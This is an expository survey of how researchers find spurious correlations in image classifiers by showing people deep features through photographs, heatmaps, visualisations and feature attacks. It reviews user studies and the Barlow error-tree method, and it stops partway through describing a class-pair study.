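# Finding spurious correlations in neural networks by human inspection, and why it does not scale to dense networks

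## Deep features, decision layers and spurious correlations

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, but a label does not mark which part of the photograph it refers to. Suppose a wildlife charity trains a network to recognise otters, and nearly every otter in its collection is swimming. Rippling water then predicts the label "otter" almost as well as the animal does, so a network that responds to water will classify most of the photographs correctly. But it may miss an otter asleep on the bank, or detect one in a picture of an empty river. A spurious correlation, like this one between water and the label, is a regularity in the training data that a classifier can exploit even though its builders meant it to learn something else.

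*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) describes a bias in image classifiers, which tend to do worse on images that lack an object's usual surroundings. One way to find the cues behind this bias is to show people what the network's internal features respond to and ask whether each pattern belongs to the object or to something around it.

### Why test accuracy does not show the problem

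Developers normally test a classifier on photographs held back from training. They split one collection at random, so the test photographs share any spurious correlations found in the training photographs. If 95 of every 100 otter photographs contain water, a network that classifies those correctly and fails on every otter photographed without water still scores 95% on the class.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but guessed at random when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white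 pixels (the moons were smaller). No test that keeps the same layout can distinguish between these rules.

The empty river is a different kind of failure, and a test set is even less likely to catch it. Test photographs show objects from the list of classes, so they may never include a picture of water alone. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call it a spurious class extension when the network predicts a class for images that don't contain it. They expect developers to notice this only after deployment.

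They also compared each network's accuracy with its reliance on such cues. The networks classify photographs from ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. For 100 of the classes, they gathered pictures that show a cue without the object, and scored each network on how well its predicted probability separates these from genuine test photographs of the class. A perfect score is 1. ResNet-101, which has 101 layers, was more accurate than the 50-layer ResNet-50 (82.8% against 81.2%) but scored lower on the cue test (0.748 against 0.851). Across all the networks compared, the more accurate ones tended to rely less on the cues, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell how much any one network relies on them. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two classifiers had strong accuracy on the same task, concerning glasses,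 but relied on different features and quite distinct spurious patterns.

Ordinary training favours these solutions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that a network first uses the cue to classify most examples, here the swimming otters, correctly and confidently. Those examples then produce little error, so there is little pressure to learn the features of the animal itself, and the network overfits to the few dry otters that are left.

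A network does not necessarily use every correlation in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports on sound classifiers whose training clips paired a target sound with an irrelevant one. For four pairs, including birds with wind, the classifiers benefited from the irrelevant sound at test time. For dogs paired with a clock, there was no evidence that they did. Someone therefore has to examine what the trained network uses, not just list the correlations in the dataset.

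### Features and the decision layer

A deep network turns an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, and in its last step turns that list into one score per class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, accordingly treat a network as two parts: a feature extractor, which is everything up to the list, and a linear decision layer, which adds up the entries. Each number in the list is a deep feature. Other papers write "neural feature" or "penultimate-layer neuron" for the same thing. The score of a class is

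f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

Here x is the image, k is the class, and φ_j(x) is the value of the j-th deep feature on that image. Σ_j sums over all the features. The weight w_kj is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the score of class k, or subtracts if the weight is negative. The bias b_k is a constant added to the score of class k for every image. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Weights and biases stay fixed after training, so only the values φ_j(x) change from one image to the next.

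An example network has two classes, "otter" and "badger", and three deep features. The first feature responds to a whiskered snout, the second to a striped face and the third to rippling water. The weights for "otter" are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, with a bias of 0. The weights for "badger" are 0.8, 2 and −1, with a bias of 0.5.

| Photograph | Snout | Stripes | Water | "Otter" score | "Badger" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
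| Otter in a river | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Otter on a grassy bank | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| River with no animal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

The network classifies the first photograph correctly, but three of the five points come from the water. On the bank, those points are gone and "badger" scores slightly higher. The network also classifies the empty river as an otter. Someone who knows that the third feature responds to water could suspect this problem from the weight of 1.5 alone, without seeing the second and third photographs.

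That last condition is hard to meet in a real network, where the features have no names. Splitting the network into deep features and a decision layer also has a limitation. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network rather than confined to particular layers. The early layers mostly contribute by encoding the spurious feature, and the later ones by losing the core feature. Someone who reads the decision layer can see that the "otter" class relies on a water feature, but if the network lost information about the otter's snout several layers earlier, no deep feature will show that.

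The other difficulty is scale. ResNet-50 has 2,048 deep features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the decision layer has 2,048,000 weights. In the standard version, practically none of these weights is zero, so each class uses practically every feature. This is a dense decision layer. In a sparse decision layer, most of the weights are exactly zero. Wong and colleagues refitted the decision layer so that each ImageNet class used only about 20 features, with a small loss of accuracy. They left the feature extractor unchanged. This leaves about 20,000 non-zero weights to inspect, and the average feature affects about ten classes instead of 1,000.

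### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because a third variable causes both of the correlated variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in 12. Most often, in 126 papers, "spurious" meant that the correlation fails to hold on new data. In 104 papers, it meant that the correlation is irrelevant to the task. Other papers judged a correlation by whether it causes harm or whether a person would use it, and many combined several meanings.

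Work that relies on human inspection mostly needs a version of the relevance reading, because people can judge it by looking at pictures. Wong and colleagues call a pattern spurious if it is part of the object's surroundings rather than the object itself, such as the road around a car. They chose this definition because people can easily verify it. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object's definition, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". The wording of the definition affects how people label features. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi told crowd workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, reasonably, because a dog without visible legs is still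 recognisable as a dog.

Neuhaus and colleagues add a condition about the network's behaviour. They consider a cue merely correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it. It becomes spurious once the classifier has learned it as a feature of the class, and harmful if the cue alone makes the network predict the class when the object is not in the image. They do not consider every spurious feature harmful, since people also use context to become more confident.

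These definitions can classify the same cue differently. In the network above, water is spurious under all of them because it is part of the surroundings, accompanies otters without being part of one, and produces the prediction "otter" by itself. If its weight for "otter" is reduced from 1.5 to 0.2 and its weight for "badger" is set to 0, the otter in the river is still recognised, with 2.4 for "otter" against 2.1 for "badger". The otter on the bank is still misclassified, with 2.0 against 2.1. The empty river now scores 0.4 for "otter" and 0.5 for "badger", so water alone no longer triggers the class "otter". Under the stricter definition of Neuhaus and colleagues, water is therefore not harmful, yet it is still part of the surroundings and still decides whether the network recognises the animal.

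If a correlation is spurious only when it fails on new data, the correlation between water and otters might not count as spurious at all. Water may keep predicting otters for years if all the charity's cameras hang either over rivers or in dry woodland.

Bell and Wang raise a more general objection to object-centred definitions. One ImageNet photograph in the class "tench" (a freshwater fish) shows a person posing with a catch. The label list has "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person", so under such a definition only the pixels of the fish are relevant. In their view, that judgement reflects the available labels more than the photograph. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from an annotator's verdict. The verdict is still not arbitrary, because most people can tell the fish from the person once the class is fixed.

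### Why the label belongs to a class–feature pair

Most of the features that people have inspected in this way come from robust models, which are networks trained adversarially. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change to each training image that most raises the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the aim as min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ is the network's adjustable numbers, x is an image, δ is a change to it within a permitted size, y is the correct label, L is the error, and E is the average over the data.

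*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed that people recognise the features of adversarially robust networks more easily than those of standard networks, which helps inspection. However, robust networks are less accurate. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 reached 74% accuracy on ImageNet and a robust one reached 61%.

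In the robust model that Wang and colleagues examined, deep feature 595 responds to flowers. It is a core feature for the class "daisy", since the flower is the object. For "monarch butterfly" it is spurious, because butterflies often sit on flowers but a flower is not part of a butterfly. Similarly, a water feature is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the class, so annotators judge class–feature pairs, each of which is one deep feature considered as evidence for one class. Each pair corresponds to a single weight w_kj in the formula.

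Sharing features between classes is hard to avoid when a network has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that some features are labeled "core" for several classes and "spurious" for several others, even where the images look quite different between classes.

Wang and colleagues had people judge 5,000 class-feature pairs, five for each ImageNet class, and found 630 spurious ones across 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues looked at ten candidates per class but counted only harmful cues, and found 322 in 233 classes. The stricter definition explains only part of the difference, because they also used a different network and judged combinations of features instead of single ones. A dense decision layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has 2,048,000 pairs, so the 5,000 that Wang and colleagues covered are about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

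## How a deep feature is made visible to a person

An annotator who judges a class–feature pair needs to know what the deep feature responds to, but the network gives only a number, φ_j(x), for each image. Researchers therefore illustrate the feature with pictures, either by selecting or marking real photographs or by synthesising new images. Every method leaves some features ambiguous, so most studies show annotators several kinds of picture.

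### Most activating images

The simplest method needs only a collection of photographs. A program runs each one through the network, records the value of the chosen feature, and displays the few photographs with the highest values. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) displayed six, and Singla and Feizi displayed five.

The viewer looks for what the photographs have in common, but they usually share several things. If the charity's collection contains only otters, the top photographs for the water feature will show otters in water, and the viewer can't tell whether the otter or the water activates the feature. Wong and colleagues tried to avoid this by drawing the photographs for one feature from two classes. Singla and Feizi object that photographs from two classes can still share several patterns. In one example from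 Singla and colleagues, the top photographs were landscapes that all contained ground, water and sky.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap marks where in each photograph the response comes from. In ResNet-50 this information is easy to get, because each deep feature is an average. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer before the deep features holds a 7 by 7 grid of numbers A_j for each feature j, and the network computes

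φ_j(x) = (1/49) Σ_{p,q} A_j(p,q)

where p and q are the row and column in the grid. To make the heatmap, a program rescales the grid so that its values run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the photograph, converts the values to colours with red as the highest, and lays the result over the photograph. The recipe comes from class activation mapping, an older method that marks the regions behind a class score. For the landscapes, the red areas fell on the ground, which ruled out water and sky.

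Each cell of the grid corresponds to a square of about 32 by 32 pixels, so the red area has soft edges and often spills onto whatever is next to the pattern. After rescaling, red marks the strongest response within one photograph, even if that response is weak compared with those in other photographs.

Singla and Feizi tested whether a feature's heatmaps focus on the same thing beyond the few photographs that annotators see. For each of 160 spurious features, they collected the 65 photographs of the class that activated the feature most, and showed crowd workers the heatmaps for the top five and the bottom five. For 152 features, or 95%, most workers said both sets focused on the same thing. This is good evidence of consistency, although heatmaps that always cover two neighbouring objects would also pass the test.

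Singla and Feizi warn that their pictures may not reveal cues such as gender or race, which do not occupy a particular region of the image.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation starts from random noise rather than a photograph, and uses gradient ascent to change the pixels so that the chosen feature, φ_j, increases. At each step, the program computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the pixels that raises φ_j fastest, and changes the image slightly in that direction. The network's weights stay fixed.

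On a standard network, plain gradient ascent mostly produces artefacts and fine-grained noise that mean nothing to a person. Wong and colleagues therefore used a software library, Lucid, that adds several constraints. In simplified form the objective is

x* = argmax_x { E_T[φ_j(T(x))] − λR(x) }

T is a random transformation, such as a small shift or rotation, and E_T is the average over such transformations. Averaging favours patterns that still activate the feature after the image has moved slightly. R(x) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The library also adjusts the image's frequency components instead of its individual pixels, which further discourages fine-grained noise. Some versions add a term that makes several visualisations of the same feature differ, since a feature may respond to more than one pattern.

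The viewer sees a dreamlike texture in which, for example, feathers or eyes repeat across the image. This image is useful because it leaves out things that merely tend to accompany the pattern in photographs. But the constraints push the image towards what people find natural, so they may account for some of its clarity. The image also shows only what produces an extreme response. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, note that a pattern that raises a feature to 70% of its maximum might never appear. The most activating photographs have the same limitation.

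### Feature attacks

A feature attack uses the same gradient ascent but starts from a real photograph x. It looks for an altered image x′ that solves

maximise φ_j(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. Singla and colleagues took 500 steps of size 1 with ε = 500. Singla and Feizi kept the same limit but took 25 steps of size 40. The photograph stays recognisable, while the pattern that the feature detects becomes exaggerated or spreads to new places.

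The feature attack helps when a heatmap covers too much. In one photograph from Singla and Feizi, the red area covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. The attack amplified the wires and left the cougar alone, so the feature was spurious for "cougar". In another case, from Singla and colleagues, the heatmaps fell on a monkey's body in one photograph, the tail in the next and the face in a third. The attack amplified the limbs and tail.

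Crowd workers relied more on the heatmaps than on the feature attacks. Singla and colleagues collected 5,971 answers about which view was most useful for 1,200 sets of pictures. Workers chose the heatmap in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%. In Singla and Feizi's study, the workers' written reasons used "highlighted", the label for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", the label for the attacks, only 29 times. That gap is partly due to the instructions, which were to consult the attacks only when the heatmaps were unclear.

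The artificial colours can also distract people. One worker described a feature for the class "great white shark" as "Psychedelic colors", and another described a sea cucumber feature as "rainbow". Both were probably describing the colouring of the heatmap or the attack.

A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated patterns, so no combination of pictures can reduce it to a single concept. When Singla and colleagues showed their displays to 14 machine-learning practitioners, four could describe the features for only one of the two classes they examined. One reason they gave was that a feature seemed to represent two or more concepts, such as sky and wires.

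### LIME and word clouds

LIME is a general method for explaining one prediction of any model. It normally divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and makes many copies with different patches hidden. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the class score from the patches that remain visible. Wong and colleagues replaced the class score with the value of a deep feature:

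φ_j ≈ β_0 + Σ_s β_s z_s

Here z_s is 1 if patch s is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and β_s estimates how much that patch adds to the feature. They applied this to the photographs that activated the feature most strongly and displayed the patches with the largest estimates. Their figures used one photograph per feature, and they reported that its patches were representative of those from a larger set.

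Unlike the heatmap above, LIME needs no grid of activations inside the network, so it works on any architecture. But it can't separate two things within the same patch, and its results depend on how the network responds to images with pieces missing. Networks haven't been trained on photographs with blacked-out regions, so the output may change because the image looks unusual, not because the pattern is gone. Singla and Feizi avoided blacking out regions in their own tests for this reason.

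The method also works on text, with words hidden instead of patches. Wong and colleagues applied LIME to a feature in every sentence of a validation set, which gave a weight for each occurrence of each word. They then averaged each word's weights over the sentences containing it. If "dull" has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in three sentences, its average is 0.4. The 30 words with the highest averages form a word cloud, and a second cloud shows the words that lower the feature most. Averaging discards context, so a word cloud cannot distinguish "good" from the "good" in "not good".

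### Why researchers picture robust models

In a standard network, many tiny pixel changes that people can't see raise a feature sharply. Gradient ascent finds these changes first, which explains the noise. Adversarial training makes the network much less sensitive to them, so gradient ascent has to make visible changes to raise the feature. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels is then enough for a robust model, without the penalties and random transformations. Wong and colleagues say this is why most of their figures show robust models.

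Singla and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on the five classes where a standard ResNet-50 failed most often, including "water jug" and "tiger cat". They found the robust network's pictures much easier to interpret, but this was their own impression, which they didn't test on other people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants used synthetic visualisations to predict which photographs would activate a unit (a single feature in any layer of a network). Participants did significantly better with a robust ResNet-50 than with a standard one. Real photographs still helped them far more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

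Most deployed networks, however, are standard ones. Singla and colleagues used the features of a robust ResNet-50 to study the errors of a standard ResNet-50. They say the features are then attributes of the data, and not necessarily part of what the inspected model computes. For example, feature 1456 of the robust network responds to buckles. The standard network misclassified 31% of all photographs labelled "purse", but 42% of those on which this feature was low. Its errors therefore depend on whether a buckle is visible, or on something correlated with buckles, but this does not show that the standard network has a buckle feature of its own.

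The procedure depends on the two networks having learned similar cues. If the standard network relies on a cue that the robust one ignores, no robust feature will show it. This can happen because adversarial training discourages some of the patterns that standard networks use. A spurious feature of the robust network may also be unimportant to the standard one, so researchers have to confirm each cue on the network they care about. They can also leave out the synthetic pictures, as Wong and colleagues did when they asked annotators about correlations in a standard ResNet-50 and showed them only its most activating photographs.

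### Do the pictures help people predict a feature?

A picture can look meaningful and still give a false idea of the feature. To test this, Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic visualisations and 92% with real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others, and results were similar whether the researchers chose units for their clear visualisations or at random.

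These numbers come from favourable conditions, because the two new photographs were from opposite extremes of the unit's range. The units also came from throughout the network, not just from the last layer, where the deep features are.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a task closer to the search for spurious cues. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly, which requires knowing which part of the image matters. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic visualisations and 60% with no reference images. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with real photographs, with a mixture of synthetic images and real photographs, and with photographs blurred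 everywhere except the most important patch.

Synthetic images made almost no difference in this experiment, although they should have had an advantage over photographs. Dog eyes almost always appear with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of them activates a unit, whereas a visualisation is supposed to isolate the cause. An annotator faces the same kind of problem when deciding whether a feature responds to an otter or to the water around it, so the small gain from any of the pictures is discouraging. However, the participants saw no heatmaps or feature attacks, which later studies added to help with this problem.

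The choice between two photographs is also flawed, because participants can beat chance without understanding the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They could rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating reference images.

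In their 2023 experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, and found that larger networks and training sets did not make units easier to interpret. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but measured against the new baselines, ViT-B/32 comes out ahead, at about 27 points above chance compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The flaw does not explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they left out the weakly activating images.

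### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

The experiments above tested whether people can use a visualisation, on the assumption that it reflects the feature. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) questioned that assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*. They modified a network so that its visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. This is possible because the visualisations are synthetic images, which differ so much from photographs that a network can treat the two differently. A company could in principle exploit this to hide a cue from an auditor, although Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that is realistic.

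Geirhos and colleagues also tested visualisations in ordinary networks. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit captures what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processes visualisations and photographs along largely different paths. They also proved that visualisations can be guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. They still consider the method useful for exploring a network.

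Photographs from the dataset avoid this problem because they are the kind of input the network normally processes. A feature attack starts from a photograph but can end up far from any natural image, so it probably has some of the same problem. This is a reason to use it as Singla and Feizi did, to choose between candidates already suggested by the photographs and heatmaps.

### The 2026 study of localizability and semanticity

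Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without a wrong answer to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of data and serve as a basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All four were in the same size class as ViT-B.

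The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder for each model, a second network that rewrites the activity of the model's last layer as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. They used these entries as features instead of the individual numbers in the layer because a single number is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they then selected the three entries that contributed most to the model's prediction. This gave between about 500 and 1,300 different features per model.

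For every feature, participants saw a synthetic visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. About 440 people were recruited, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave the roughly 13,400 responses in the analysis.

In the localizability task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap of that photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

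s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, which the researchers define as chance, and a click on the strongest pixel scores about 1. If 70% of the pixels lie below the mean, a click on a pixel that exceeds 85% of them scores 0.75. This adjustment makes it fair to compare features that respond to a small spot with features that respond to half the image.

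In the semanticity task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is how well each description matched image crops around the feature's strongest responses, as measured by a separate copy of CLIP. Its chance level was 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100.

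| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

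Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People still located features well above chance in all six models, so the pictures were informative even for the worst model. The models' ranking broadly held when the researchers scored the clicks against heatmaps from a different method, although the scores fell.

The researchers found no significant correlation between a model's interpretability scores and its performance on ImageNet or two other visual tasks, though with only six models this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The scores did correlate with locality, the degree to which a feature responds to a confined region instead of the whole image. The correlation was 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Models also tended to score higher when their representations of broad similarity matched people's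 judgments, for instance that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models develop diffuse features that mix an object with the scene around it. Such features would make background cues harder to find, because annotators have to separate the object from the scene. The study did not ask participants to do that. It also used dictionary entries instead of single deep features and included no robust models, so its scores do not transfer directly to the annotation studies described so far.

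Participants' confidence poorly predicted how well they understood a feature. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and agreed least on how to describe them.

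## How features are chosen and what annotators are asked

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has about two million class–feature pairs, so researchers can show people only a few. Annotators can only find a cue in the pairs they see, so the choice of pairs matters as much as the questions annotators are asked. Singla and colleagues built Barlow, a system that chooses features associated with the network's mistakes. Wong and colleagues chose features that count towards two classes at once. Singla and Feizi chose the features that add most to a class's score, and published the results as the Salient ImageNet dataset. All three teams recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

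| | Barlow | Class-pair study | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
| Basis for choosing them | Mutual information with errors | Substantial weight for two classes | Average contribution to the class score |
| Pictures in each task | Six photographs, heatmaps, feature attacks | Six photographs | Five photographs, heatmaps, feature attacks |
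| Number of tasks | 1,200 | 1,000 for each of two decision layers | 1,160, later 5,000 |
| Annotators per task | 5 (4 for 29 tasks) | 5 | 5 |
| Pay per task | $0.50 | $0.07 | $0.10 |

### Barlow: features associated with errors

Singla and colleagues took the idea for their program, Barlow, from fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method for tracing a failure to its causes. Barlow starts with a set of photographs and a record of which ones the network misclassified. It gets its features from a separate robust ResNet-50.

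Barlow handles one class at a time and can group the photographs in two ways. A label group for "purse" contains every photograph labelled "purse", so its errors are photographs of purses the network classified as something else. A prediction group contains every photograph the network classified as a purse, so its errors are photographs of other objects.

Within a group, the program calculates the mutual information between each feature and the errors:

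I(E; φ_j) = H(E) − H(E | φ_j)

E is 1 for a misclassified photograph and 0 for a correctly classified one. H(E) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a randomly drawn photograph is misclassified, and equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for an error rate of p. H(E | φ_j) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the value of feature j. A feature therefore scores high if the errors gather at one end of its range, high or low. Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest scores.

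The program then fits a decision tree to these features. Each split in the tree divides the photographs by whether one feature is above or below a threshold, and the program picks the split that best separates errors from correct classifications. The tree has at most three levels, so at most three conditions describe each final group, called a leaf. Singla and colleagues kept the trees this small because people can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once.

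Each leaf has an error rate, which is the share of its photographs that the network misclassifies, and an error coverage, which is the share of the group's errors that fall in the leaf. In their evaluation, Singla and colleagues looked for leaves with an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the group's and a coverage above 20%. For label groups on a standard ResNet-50, one-level trees had such a leaf in 60% of classes, and three-level trees had one in 90%. For prediction groups, the figures were 21% and 65%.

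### The purse example

The buckle feature mentioned earlier shows how to read a tree. Singla and colleagues used the training photographs here because ImageNet has about 1,300 of them per class and only 50 for validation. A tree with a single split divided the photographs labelled "purse" at a value of 0.3641 for this feature. The leaf below that value had an error rate of 41.8%, compared with 30.9% overall, and contained 64% of all the errors. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

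| Photographs labelled "purse" | Share of the class | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature below 0.3641 | 47% | 41.8% | 64% |
| Buckle feature 0.3641 or above | 53% | 21.0% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 30.9% | 100% |

The network is about twice as likely to fail on a purse when the buckle feature is low. Even so, it recognises 58% of those purses, so nobody could use the split to predict individual errors. By the formula, the split removes about 0.04 of the initial 0.89 bits of uncertainty about errors. Singla and colleagues say the trees are meant to give engineers a few useful descriptions of failures, not to predict them.

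They summarise a tree by its average leaf error rate, weighting each leaf by its share of the errors. For the purse tree this is 0.418 × 0.641 + 0.210 × 0.359 = 0.343, compared with 0.309 for the whole class. A tree that perfectly separated errors from correct classifications would score 1.

Singla and colleagues call a purse's buckle an overemphasised feature rather than a spurious one. Such a feature is part of the object, but the network relies on it so heavily that it fails when the feature is missing. In other trees, the features came from the surroundings. For photographs labelled "monastery", the error rate rose from 38.6% to 63.5% when a greenery feature was low. Among photographs that the network classified as a Rhodesian ridgeback (a breed of dog), it rose from 20.9% to 31.8% when a dog collar feature was low. For "maillot", a tight one-piece garment, the direction was reversed,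 and errors became more common when a water feature was high.

The tree treats all of these alike. It finds a feature whose value is associated with errors, but it does not establish that the pattern causes the errors. A person has to decide whether the pattern is part of the object.

### How crowd workers and engineers used Barlow's features

The crowd study tested whether people can describe the features. Singla and colleagues picked 60 classes for the label groups, 20 each with high, medium and low error rates, and did the same for the prediction groups. They took ten features from each of these 120 groups. The 312 workers described a feature once in up to three words and again in up to 15. They also rated how easy the feature was to understand and how confident they were, but did not judge whether it was spurious.

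The average ratings for both ease and confidence were above 3 for more than 800 of the 1,200 features. The researchers also compared the descriptions using word vectors, which represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Agreement was higher for longer descriptions, and it tended to be higher when the photographs contained a few prominent objects.

Workers could disagree about what a feature responds to even when they rated it easy to describe. For example, they found one feature for the class "scuba diver" easy, but their short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". The measured similarity of these descriptions was zero. Workers who disagree this much about what a feature responds to are unlikely to agree on whether it is spurious, except by chance.

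The second study involved 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, all with experience in computer vision. In a one-hour session, each imagined being on a team about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and looked for the causes of its errors in two class groups. The first group came from five that the researchers had preselected because crowd workers found their main features easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. Participants saw a two-level tree, with photographs, error rates and pictures of the features for each leaf.

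Four participants could describe the features for only one group, and some of them wanted to see more than five example photographs. Participants then judged whether each feature was necessary for the task or a spurious correlation. One said that a feature for "seat belt" looked like "a hair detector". Another suspected that the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. To fix errors, participants most often proposed collecting more data. For example, one engineer wanted to check whether most training photographs of tiger cats had a green background and, if so, add more varied photographs.

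These answers are the kind of hypotheses a developer needs. But the study had no comparison group working without Barlow, and nobody tested whether the suspected correlations were real. The study is therefore good evidence that engineers can form hypotheses from the pictures, but little evidence about how often they are right.

### Why Barlow misses cues that produce correct answers

A spurious feature often helps the network classify photographs from the usual collection. Suppose the wildlife charity has 1,000 photographs of otters, all in water, and the network uses the water to classify every one correctly. E is then 0 for every photograph, so H(E) is 0 and no feature has mutual information with the errors. Barlow therefore finds no useful split, even though the network relies entirely on the water.

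If 50 of the 1,000 otters are on dry land and the network misclassifies exactly those, H(E) is 0.29 bits and the water feature accounts for all of it, so Barlow would find the cue. The method works when the collection includes enough photographs in which the cue fails. Prediction groups have the same limitation, since an empty river misclassified as an otter can appear in one only if the collection includes pictures of empty rivers.

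Singla and Feizi gave this as their reason for choosing features without considering the model's errors. In practice, the standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of their "drake" photographs correctly, although their noise tests suggested that it depended heavily on the water around the bird.

### The class-pair study

Wong and colleagues also chose features without using errors. For each decision layer they studied, they randomly selected 1,000 pairs of classes that share a deep feature, considering only features whose weight for both classes was more than 5% of the maximum weight. For each class in the pair, they took the three photographs that activated the feature most strongly. An annotator saw all six photographs grouped under the two class names, which are "marimba" and "ice lolly" in their sample task.

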